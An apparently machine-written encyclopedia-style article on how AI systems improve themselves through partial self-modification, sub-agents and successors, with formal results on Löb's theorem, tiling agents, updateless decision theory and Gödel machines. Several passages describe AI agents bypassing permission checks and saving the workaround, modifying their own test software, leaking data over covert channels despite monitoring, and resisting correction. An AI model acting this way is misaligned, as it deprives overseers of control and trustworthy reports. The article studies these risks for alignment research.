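# Partial self-modification and sub-agent creation as routes to AI self-improvement

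## What it means for an AI to improve part of itself or build another agent

Self-improvement, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a process in which an AI system makes itself, or the system that will replace it, more capable. Existing systems mostly do this in one of two ways. In partial self-modification, a system changes one component, such as its tools or memory, and leaves the others as they were. In sub-agent creation, it leaves itself unchanged and starts another agent, which is a program that takes actions towards a goal, such as running commands or editing files, rather than only answering questions. Popular accounts tend to picture a full rewrite, in which a program can replace any of its components, including its goal and its procedure for judging changes. The best-known theoretical example is the Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any of its own code once it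 has proved that the rewrite would be useful.

### Origins

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

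That argument relies on successors, agents that take over from the ones that made them. But in 1965 Good also noticed that a machine could change itself piece by piece, and treated this as a near substitute for building another agent. The idea appears in an aside about a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good doubted that the refusal would prevent improvement, because a machine that kept adding new equipment to itself could still end up improved "out of all recognition".

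Hall (2007) argued in *Self-Improving AI* that if people can, given enough time, build an AI equal to a human, that AI could build another at the same level. But neither the people nor the AI would necessarily be able to go on improving without limit. An intelligence explosion therefore requires the further premise that each machine can build something better than itself.

The term "seed AI" comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. The weaker an AI is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand, so an early seed AI would have to work on small parts with "simple and clear-cut performance metrics supplied by the programmers". Once it has improved a component, that component is no longer purely the work of humans, and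 a later gain in the AI's general ability may let it improve the same component again. Yudkowsky expected this second round of gains to be small compared with the programmers' own improvements if the AI had improved only a few components.

### Six routes, on one coding agent

A coding agent that receives bug reports and repairs software is one example. It is built around a large language model, a neural network whose weights, the numbers set by training, determine how it responds. The ordinary software around the model is called the scaffold. It consists of a prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each task), a memory of notes from earlier repairs, tools for running commands and editing files, and the code that connects these parts. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same thing a harness. The model and scaffold both run on hardware.

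Three more parts handle changes to the agent. The improver proposes them. In this example, it is the same model with a different prompt, which reads records of failed repairs and suggests edits. The evaluator scores each proposed change, for example by testing the changed agent on two hundred old bugs with known fixes. An acceptance rule then determines whether the change stays. The simplest rule keeps any change that raises the score.

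| Route | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the scaffold | Prompt, memory, tools or the code around the model | Weights and hardware |
| Retrain the weights | The numbers inside the network | Scaffold and hardware |
| Get faster hardware | Speed, and how much the agent can attempt in a day | Weights and scaffold |
| Run copies | The number of running instances | Weights and scaffold, which every copy shares at the start |
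| Start narrow sub-agents | New agents appear, each with its own prompt and a few tools | The parent agent, which keeps running |
| Train a successor | Possibly everything, and the predecessor hands over its work | Whatever the predecessor or its owners carry across |

The scaffold consists of text and code, so people can read an edit and often undo it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The effects of retraining are harder to trace. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, point out that learned changes can spread across a model's parameters and affect behaviour well beyond the examples that introduced them. Changing the weights may therefore affect everything the agent does, even though they are only one component. Changes to memory can also be hard to undo. When an agent condenses old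 notes into general procedures, it can lose the record of where each procedure came from, and deleting everything that depends on a bad note may also remove useful abilities.

Hardware is the route Good had in mind, and Yudkowsky thought it might be a large one: a project with an important result could attract the money for a much bigger cluster of computers and give its AI hundreds of times the computing power. Copying is cheaper still, at least for anyone who already has machines to run the copies on. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counted instant copying and quick editing of source code among the advantages that AI systems would have over human programmers. Yudkowsky was less taken with copies. People pool many brains because they cannot build one big brain, and an AI project with a fixed stock of hardware might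 do better to run a single large mind on all of it. (Six humans have a fair advantage over one human, on this reckoning, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.)

A sub-agent has a narrower job than a copy. The coding agent might start one just to find every place where the software calls a certain function, with permission only to read files. Neither copies nor sub-agents require changing the weights, but an agent's behaviour can still change while its weights stay the same. Gong and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents with fixed weights, working together under repeated feedback on their tasks, developed covert channels and leaked confidential information through them, despite explicit restrictions and monitoring of their messages.

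The coding agent could train a successor by writing practice problems, running a training job on them, giving the resulting model a new scaffold and handing over its work. If it only retrains its own weights overnight and the new version starts work in the morning, it could equally be described as modifying itself or as building a successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) treats self-modification as a special case of building a successor, in which the successor happens to share most of its builder's code. A single account of when an agent should approve of a new agent then covers self-modification too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents "tiling" when they approve of later agents with the same design features, including goals, so that those features repeat from one agent to the next.

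They also remarked that most self-modifications should leave most of the AI unchanged. If the coding agent finds a faster way to search files, it has a reason to replace its search tool, but not its goal or the mathematics it uses to check its own reasoning. A theory under which every small edit forces a change of that size is flawed. Yampolskiy thought that strongly self-improving systems might instead replace most of their source code from one generation to the next. It then becomes unclear what "self" refers to, and Yampolskiy preferred to describe such a system as trying to create a different system that is better at the same goals.

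Over many steps, modifying part of an agent becomes more like building a new one. If each edit replaces a random twentieth of the code, a hundred edits leave about 0.6 percent of the original. Keeping each edit small therefore doesn't by itself protect any particular part of the agent. For the agent's goal to survive many edits, something has to keep them from changing it or restore it afterwards.

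### Changes that end with the task, changes that last, and recursion

Suppose the coding agent's first repair fails its tests, so the agent reads the error message and tries again. The second attempt is better, but the agent itself is unchanged when the task ends. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this test-time scaling, which means using extra computation to get better results, typically with no lasting change to the model. They contrast it with test-time learning, in which the system changes its prompt, its memory or some of its parameters and keeps the changes. The two can overlap, because a system can use extra computation to produce checked answers and then learn from them.

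A change counts as partial self-modification only if it lasts, and an example from Gong and colleagues shows why this matters for safety. Two coding agents use the same workaround, bypassing a permission check to complete a repair. One retains nothing afterward. The other receives a high score, saves the workaround as a reusable skill and uses it in later jobs. A model trained on the records of those jobs may also learn the workaround.

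Recursion asks for more than persistence. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where Xₖ is whatever the round is meant to improve at version k, Φₖ is the feedback, and Iₖ is the improver. If I is the same in every round, this is repeated optimisation, and it stays repeated optimisation however many rounds it runs. It becomes recursive when a round changes I itself and later rounds use the new version. When the coding agent saves a repair as a skill, it makes a lasting change. When it rewrites the instructions by which its improver looks for new skills, it makes a recursive one. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, draw the line in the same place: repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement.

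The letter I in that formula covers proposing, evaluating, selecting and applying changes. For safety questions, it helps to distinguish the improver, which proposes changes, from the evaluator and the acceptance rule, because people can let an AI propose changes and judge them themselves.

Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2002 between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a constant process works on a growing stock of material, as human brains of roughly constant design have worked on a body of culture that grows at an accelerating rate. Self-improvement is strong when improvements to the material also improve the process that makes them.

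In the coding agent, the improver and the worker are hard to separate because they run on the same weights. Retraining the agent to fix bugs therefore also changes the improver, even if its instructions stay the same, and the changed improver may or may not make better proposals. To find out, researchers can give the old and new improvers the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare the gains. Liu and colleagues report such a comparison for AIDE², a system in which a fixed outer improver rewrites a research agent. They used the rewritten agent as an improver and compared it with the original outer improver over three runs of fifty steps each. One finished at about 0.780 and the other at about 0.782, a gap too small to show that either is better. A series of stronger agents therefore doesn't prove that the process producing them has improved.

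In Yampolskiy's view, buying hardware doesn't meet the definition either. More memory makes almost any system perform better, but it doesn't make the system better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory. A faster computer does let the system try more candidate improvements per day, but it doesn't improve how the system searches for them.

Recursive self-improvement can level off rather than accelerate. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and is applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster, the second 3 percent, and after a few more the gain falls to zero. Wu and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that no study had yet established unrestricted or reliably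 accelerating self-improvement.

People may also do part of the work. An engineer who reads the coding agent's proposals and installs the good ones is part of the loop. Gong and colleagues use "loop closure" for the extent to which the system sets its own tasks, obtains feedback, and proposes, selects and commits changes without outside help. Loop closure is separate from the depth of the changes. A system can make shallow changes to a prompt with almost no help, or change the training procedure with a person approving every step.

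### The safety properties at stake

A change that makes the coding agent better at repairs can leave it safer, less safe or about as safe as before. "Safe" covers several properties, and an agent can have some without the others.

Goal preservation means that later versions of an agent pursue the same goal as the earlier one. A standard argument holds that a capable agent would preserve its goal without being told to. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives this argument for an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The future usually scores higher on U if the agent continues to maximise U, so the agent has a reason to keep its goal intact. It may still be unable to do so. The coding agent's goal is spread across its prompt and the habits that training left in its weights, and a training run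 meant to improve its Python could change those habits without anyone intending it.

Corrigibility conflicts with this. An AI is corrigible if it does not resist when the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. By the argument just given, an agent that maximises U and learns that its programmers wanted a different function has a reason to stop them from making the switch. Soares and colleagues define corrigibility by four requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Finally, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too. A coding agent that stops on command while its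 sub-agents continue editing files fails this last requirement.

Each change to an agent also makes earlier test results a less reliable guide to how it behaves now. This problem is worst when the improver changes because, as Gong and colleagues note, tests designed for the old improver may not cover the candidates that a new one generates. They give the example of a coding agent that learns to modify the software that runs its tests. A check for bypassed permissions would not flag this agent.

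A self-improving system is predictable to people if someone can say in advance, at least roughly, what its later versions will do. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked whether this predictability could survive many generations of self-improvement. He argued that self-improvement should push systems towards one architecture, which economic theory already describes. This is only partly reassuring because, in his view, that architecture brings drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. If he is right, people might foresee a distant successor's broad tendencies, which they might not like, without being able to foresee any of its individual edits.

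Limits on side effects keep an agent from changing more of the world than its task requires. The coding agent, for example, might be allowed to change files in only one folder. The scaffold and hardware often enforce these limits, so a change to either can remove them even if the goal and weights stay the same. Gong and colleagues describe how this could happen in chip design, where an automated repair passes every functional simulation but weakens a condition that controls access. Anyone who reuses the repaired module carries the weakness into the next design.

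Finally, human control of the evaluator means that people decide which tests a proposed change must pass, but it doesn't guarantee that the tests are good. An evaluator that rewards finished repairs and doesn't check for permission violations will keep admitting the unsafe workaround. People who control the evaluator can add a security check once they notice the problem. If the agent can rewrite the procedure that admits new skills, however, it can remove that check, and every later skill then has to pass only the weaker procedure. In the seed AI of 2002, the programmers had this control more or less by default, because an AI that understands only small parts of itself needs someone else to define what counts as an improvement.

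## Proofs about when an agent can trust the agent it builds

An agent that runs its own acceptance rule needs some basis for approving a change. The strictest would be a mathematical proof that the changed agent will still successfully pursue the old one's goal. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent that requires such a proof could still approve agents like itself. In the most straightforward version of their model, it can't approve them, however small the change.

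### An agent that acts only on proof

The model has a goal G, which the world either meets or doesn't, and an agent with a system of axioms and rules of proof, T. The agent takes an action b only if it can prove in T that doing b brings about G, written b → G. If it finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing.

Following an example of theirs, suppose the agent can write a number into each of two registers, and G is the condition that the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. A correct pair pays $20, leaving the registers alone pays $0, and a wrong pair costs $1000. The penalty is so large that it makes sense to insist on proof. The agent tries 2 and 6, proves in a couple of lines of arithmetic that they work, and writes them into the registers.

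The agent could also build another agent to fill the registers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this new agent an offspring, a word that covers both sub-agents and successors. The offspring, B, follows the same rule as its parent, A, so it writes a pair only after proving in T that the pair achieves G. If B finds no proof, it leaves the registers alone, which carries no penalty. Building B is itself one of A's actions, so A must first prove that any pair B writes will achieve G.

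A could do that by working out in advance that B will write 2 and 6, and then checking the pair. But A would then have done B's job, and there would be little point in building B. If B is faster or cleverer than A, A may not be able to work out what B will do at all. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopted what they called the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. According to this principle, a builder generally can't predict the particular actions of an agent smarter than itself, so it has to base its trust on the agent's general properties. For example, the programmers of a strong chess program can't predict its moves, or they could play as well as it does, but they can still be confident that it will beat them because they know it chooses moves in order to win.

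Similarly, A knows that B acts only on proofs in T. A must still infer from this that B's actions will succeed.

### Where Löb's theorem blocks the inference

Write □φ for "T proves φ". From B's design, A can prove that if B takes action b, then □(b → G). To conclude that b really does bring about G, A needs one more step:

□(b → G) → (b → G)

In words, if T proves that b leads to G, then b does lead to G. People who trust T make this inference without noticing, but A has to prove that it holds for every action B might take, and A can use only T to do so.

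Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. It states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. T can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can prove the statement itself.

This problem arises even in the simple register example. The numbers 3 and 5 have the right sum, but their product is 15. A can easily prove that they are wrong, but before building B, it must also rule out that B will write them because of a faulty proof. Let φ be the statement that 3 times 5 is 12. If A could prove in T that φ is true if it has a proof, then by Löb's theorem T would prove φ and be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, A can't prove that B won't write 3 and 5.

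The theorem has a short proof. T can express a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". T can also check its own proof of ψ, so it proves that it proves ψ. Putting the two together, T proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Now add the assumption that T proves □φ → φ. It follows that T proves □ψ → φ.
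4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has just proved ψ. It can verify that it has done so, which gives □ψ, and with step 3 that gives φ.

The argument holds no matter how much A and B differ. Suppose the coding agent justified all its actions by proofs in T and wanted to replace its file-search tool with a faster one. The new version would still act on any proof in T, so to approve it, the old version would need the step that Löb's theorem blocks. For the same reason, the agent couldn't approve an exact copy of itself, or a plan to leave a decision until tomorrow if it had to prove today that its decision tomorrow would be good.

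An agent can approve an offspring that reasons in a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve an offspring that reasons in T₀, because it can infer that whatever the offspring proves in T₀ is true. The offspring can't approve another agent that uses the same system, so each generation must use a weaker one. A coding agent that started at T₁₀₀ and replaced one tool a night would reach T₀ after a hundred nights and could approve no more replacements. Each replacement would also have left it able to prove less, although it was supposed to be an improvement. Logicians can define levels beyond all the finite ones, but any descent through those levels also ends after finitely many steps.

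The obstacle depends on how much freedom the offspring has. If B adds and multiplies its two numbers before writing them, and writes them only when the results are 8 and 12, then T can prove directly that B never writes a wrong pair. A can approve this B without giving up any strength. The obstacle arises when B may act on any proof in T, as an agent with its parent's full range would. By this standard, a narrow sub-agent with a fixed test is therefore much easier to trust than a full copy of the parent.

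### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two technical ways to let the chain continue forever. One uses an endless sequence of proof systems, in which system number n trusts system number n + 1 provided that n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each system can check its own number and so does trust the next. No system can prove that the condition holds at every level, which blocks Löb's argument. The other, Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, puts a symbol κ, standing for some unspecified number, into the agent's proofs. A parent reasoning at level κ approves an offspring at level κ − 1. Neither ever specifies the number, so the two can have the same written design.

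Both constructions avoid the contradiction, but they give little reason why a sensible reasoner should trust its own methods. It would be odd if the safety of a coding agent's new search tool depended on the code numbers of proofs in set theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought they had only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. They also described their extension to probabilistic environments as very crude, and they left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

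James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* takes a simpler approach. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The programmer wants every program in every chain of successors to accept the chocolate. A program is "good" if every chain of accepted successors starting from it keeps taking the chocolate. The natural design accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor if T proves that the successor is good. This program can't accept itself. For T to prove this program good, T would have to prove that any program is good if T proves it good. That claim covers even a program that refuses chocolate, and Löb's theorem then yields a contradiction as before.

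Payor's repair redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that can be proved good in this same sense. When the program considers itself, it has to show that any successor it accepts has a proof of goodness. This is trivially true, because it accepts only successors for which it has found such a proof. The parent no longer certifies that all later proofs will be correct, only that a proof will exist for each successor the program accepts.

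The approach has two weaknesses. Someone outside the system must still trust that T proves only true things to conclude from "a proof exists" that there will be actual chocolate. The program also rejects some harmless successors, including one that searches for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, which is only one step removed from the program's own method. Payor calls the approach brittle and notes that someone else had proposed the idea thirteen years earlier.

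A commenter on Payor's post asked whether near-certainty could replace proof. It might, but the risk has to shrink with each generation. If each successor has a 1 percent chance of abandoning the goal, it has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred generations. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves each time, the total stays below 2 percent however many generations there are. Payor replied that this replaces one difficulty with another, because the agent then needs a reason to think its probabilities about safety are sensible.

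### Trust as having no wish to interfere

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the demand for proof. In its definition, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at a later moment if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the later one. This trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, since an agent might be content to leave its later self alone when the only alternatives are bad. The agent only has to expect that leaving its later self alone will turn out at least as well as interfering, and doesn't have to certify that the later self will never make a mistake.

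Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removed the old obstacle, but for a positive result they still needed a way of making decisions that an agent would not want to replace.

Standard decision theories don't guarantee that an agent can trust its later self. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that follows causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best consequences from here on, would refuse. If this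 agent heard about the game the day before, it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays, because it could not trust its later self to pay, even though that self has the same goal.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. The reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, judged across a probability distribution over the ways the world might go.

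Let π be a policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation, and let u be utility. There are two versions, and both calculate expected utility, E, from the agent's original beliefs rather than beliefs updated on what it has just seen.

- UDT 1.0: on seeing o, take the action a with the highest E(u | π(o) = a).
- UDT 1.1: choose the whole policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).

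The theorem for UDT 1.1 is nearly immediate. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same behavior without it. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then act as the rewired robot would have. By fairness, the two policies have the same value. A UDT 1.1 agent already picks the best policy, so a self-modifying policy can be as good as its choice but not better.

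Demski and colleagues did not find this result very satisfying, because the agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation, so it never relies on a later decision. The result violates the Vingean principle. A realistic agent can't compute in advance what it will do in every situation, and has to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

UDT 1.0 takes each decision separately, which lets it fall into traps of its own making. Their first theorem for it rules out these traps by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each action in that policy at least as good as its own action. It follows easily that the agent trusts itself, but the result rests on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

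The main theorem shows that, under five assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. It derives this trust from what the agent knows about its own decision rule.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification |
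| Fine-Grained Fairness | Rewriting a response is worth the same as already having that response |
| Action Coordination | The best response to the other observation, judged alone, is also the one that belongs to the best pair of responses |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that each of its choices will follow the UDT 1.0 rule |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values "whatever response the best pair calls for" at least as highly as the best pair itself |

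### Two buttons, two observations

A game that Demski and colleagues use to explain UDT 1.0 also shows the effect of the assumptions. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to press again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. The agent knows these rules throughout. Its policy assigns one response to each of its two observations, "first time" and "second time".

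Suppose the agent initially believes that its other press has a 20 percent chance of being green, whatever it does now. On the first press, green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so a UDT 1.0 agent presses red. The same calculation leads it to press red the second time, and it gets $5 instead of the $10 it could have had. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies and chooses green twice.

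In a variant of the problem, the UDT 1.0 agent has a third option on the first press, which is to press green and rewrite its own code so that it will press green the second time too. The rewrite changes only that one response. Under Fine-Grained Fairness the option is worth $10, against $4 for the best alternative, so the agent takes it. The agent rightly doesn't trust its later self. The theorem doesn't apply because Action Coordination fails, since the best second press is red when judged alone, but the best pair of presses is two greens.

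Suppose instead that each green press earns $5 and each red press earns nothing. Green is now best on both occasions, whether the agent considers them separately or together, so Action Coordination holds. Pressing green and forcing a second green is worth $10. Pressing green and leaving the second press alone is worth $5 plus $5 times the probability that the later self presses green. If the agent puts that probability at 90 percent, leaving the second press alone is worth $9.50, and the agent would still rather interfere. To trust its later self, the agent must expect the full $10 without interfering. The last two assumptions in the table ensure this, because the agent is certain that its later self will follow the rule and expects the rule to earn the maximum available.

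Demski and colleagues regard this last requirement as a weakness. They compare it to knowing exactly how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent satisfies the Vingean principle because it needn't predict its later actions, but it has to estimate their value as accurately as if it could. The second game suggests that the requirement may matter less in practice than in the theorem, where the fairness assumption leaves out the cost of rewriting code. Rewriting usually costs something, and if it cost more than 50 cents, the agent in that game would leave its later self unchanged.

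### What the assumptions leave out

Limited Self-Modification excludes nearly all the routes by which existing systems improve. Retraining the weights or adding a line to the prompt may change the response to every observation at once. Adding a note to memory doesn't count as self-modification, because Demski and colleagues treat memory as part of what the agent observes. In their terms, a coding agent that saves an unsafe workaround as a skill has the same policy as before and has only changed what it will observe later. Hardware changes don't count either, as long as the hardware runs the software faithfully. They also assume that a self-modification always works as intended, which no training run does.

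They think it should be possible to relax the one-response limit a good deal, though they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences.

The conclusion also doesn't rule out self-modification. An agent that never strictly prefers to modify itself may still be indifferent, and so might do it anyway. If a safeguard never affects the agent's utility, for example, the theorem gives the agent no reason to remove it or to keep it. The theorems also don't address whether the utility function was a good one to begin with. Demski and colleagues think it is perhaps more important to ask when people can justifiably trust an AI's decisions than when an AI can trust itself. The same framework might eventually cover corrigibility, which would require the AI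 to trust people enough not to interfere with them.

These theorems also assume that the agent has unlimited time to think. It holds coherent beliefs about its own beliefs, and no practical computer could do the calculations involved. For a more realistic agent, Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent hasn't had time to settle. It guarantees that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money against the agent's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. But logical induction works badly with UDT. A UDT agent honours the commitments that its original beliefs would have favoured, and a logical inductor's original beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't yet done any thinking.

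Demski and colleagues illustrate the behaviour they want instead with a variant of the coin game in which the coin is biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor pays out according to what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, the agent should learn from them and hand over the $10 only if it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. A good updateless agent would use what it has learned unless it has a reason to disregard it. They don't yet know how to get the same behaviour when the new information comes from thinking longer rather than from observation.

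### Later attempts to relax the theorem

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, by a mathematics PhD student who signs as Ed, relaxes the requirement that the agent know exactly how well its later self will do. Suppose the agent underestimates its later self by ε, as the 90 percent agent did by 50 cents. Ed shows that this error does not grow in the proof, so the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. An agent that plays repeatedly and records what each combination of actions earned can then reduce its errors, and over many rounds its average preference for self-modification goes to zero.

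That guarantee concerns an average over many rounds, and self-modification may be irreversible. If an agent strongly preferred to rewrite itself in a thousand rounds out of a million, the average would still be close to zero, but acting on that preference once could change the agent permanently.

Ed's result has further conditions. In one version, what the agent believes about one of its responses must not depend on the other. A second version drops this condition, but the agent may then settle into a policy it trusts that is worse than the best available. A third version guarantees the best policy if the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions repeatedly, with decreasing frequency. That is harmless with coloured buttons but could be disastrous if one of the combinations does serious damage. All three versions are still restricted to a single response. Ed leaves open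 the case of a successor with a separate system of beliefs, which is the case that matters when an agent trains a new model.

Demski has tried to strengthen the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. In the first button game, a message that survived the memory wipe could let the agent match its second press to its first. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), work on the theorem began with an informal proof sketch that turned out to be wrong. In the essay *coherent care*, written in preparation for another tiling theorem, Demski reports struggling to narrow many ideas for improvement down to one achievable next step. The longer-term plan, according to Demski's profile page at the research training programme MATS, is still to start with an agent that trusts itself and work towards the conditions under which people can trust AI.

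### Judging changes in general

Several papers from 2026 reach pessimistic conclusions by a different argument, based on Rice's theorem. By this theorem from the theory of computation, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. The usual way to show that a proposed decider fails is to write a program that runs the decider on its own description and then does the opposite of what the decider's answer implies.

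*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) extends this kind of argument from single programs to the relation between an agent and a proposed modification of it. It also includes a result about drift, in which the score the agent optimises diverges from the objective it was supposed to measure, and true performance falls. The agent's goal never changes, so a guarantee of goal preservation would not have prevented the loss.

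These results rule out a procedure that judges every possible change correctly, but they allow a cautious rule that approves only the changes it can verify and therefore rejects some good ones. Löb's theorem is a bigger obstacle to such a rule, because an agent that acts only on proof is already as cautious as it could be and still can't approve an exact copy of itself.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both limits to self-improving language models. In its approach, the system accepts approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period rather than certifying it outright, so the system does not have to prove its own reliability. This offers no protection against a fault that appears only after the period ends, so each successor in a long line would need a fresh assessment.

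Another possibility is to have a second AI check the first. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that this only moves the problem to the second AI. A supervisor that can judge a self-modifying system must be at least as expressive as that system. If the supervisor also modifies itself, no general procedure can decide whether its verdicts will remain reliable after its next change. Adding a supervisor for the supervisor raises the same problem, and so on without end. The argument depends on every supervisor being free to modify itself. If people keep one of them fixed, self-modification can't make its verdicts unreliable. That supervisor still can't judge every program correctly, and would have to reject the ones it can't verify.

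## Formal results on changing one component at a time

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, too, changes itself only on the strength of a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described it as a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world and could be any existing learning program. The other part searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u. For each candidate rewrite, it looks for a proof that

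u(run the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

Once the machine has such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher and u.

The right-hand side includes every rewrite the machine might find if it waited. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for an alternative, which is why Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. This optimality is relative to the machine's current utility function and axioms. For example, the machine could adopt a new goal only after proving that the switch scores better by the old one.

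Although the machine may change everything at once, Schmidhuber expected limited rewrites to be easier to prove useful than total ones. In one example, an agent has no food at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying at home. It may also be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than the edit takes, without calculating how much utility the machine will gain. A machine with a lifetime of 100 years might also prove that it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware. If it received no reward in those years and reward afterwards was proportional to computing speed, the new computer would have to be at least 11 percent faster to make up for the lost reward.

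Outside simple cases, such proofs are hard to find. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some useful rewrites. A real machine must also ignore any rewrite whose proof it can't find with the time and memory it has. The Löbian obstacle can also block a proof if the rewritten machine will still act on proofs. Schmidhuber was less concerned about Rice's theorem, because it applies to programs with infinitely many possible inputs, and a machine with a limited lifetime encounters only finitely many events.

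The axioms may be a bigger problem in practice. Suppose the coding agent could switch to a search tool that is faster on large projects and slower on small ones. Whether the switch helps depends on which bug reports arrive over the next year. The Gödel machine can reason about probabilities, but someone has to supply axioms about future bug reports, and any proof that the switch helps is only as good as those axioms. Engineers routinely keep changes they can't prove useful because the changes did well in tests. This weakens Schmidhuber's reply to worries about missing proofs, which was that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and the working systems named after it also rely on tests.

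### Changing the policy or the goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines which self-modifications an agent would choose, assuming it knows which of its actions modify it. The paper leaves out the search for proofs.

In their model, the agent acts at each step and observes the result. Its policy π determines the next action from the history so far. Its utility function u gives every step a score from 0 to 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The second step's score is multiplied by γ, the third's by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that scores 1 at every step forever has a total of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

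In the model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice about the agent itself. In policy modification, the agent chooses the policy it will follow from the next step on, and its utility function stays fixed. In utility modification, it chooses its next utility function and then follows the policy that is best according to that function. Ordinary learning is neither kind of modification, because a policy already takes the whole history into account. The agent can make any modification at any step, so a guarantee for this agent also covers agents with less ability to modify themselves.

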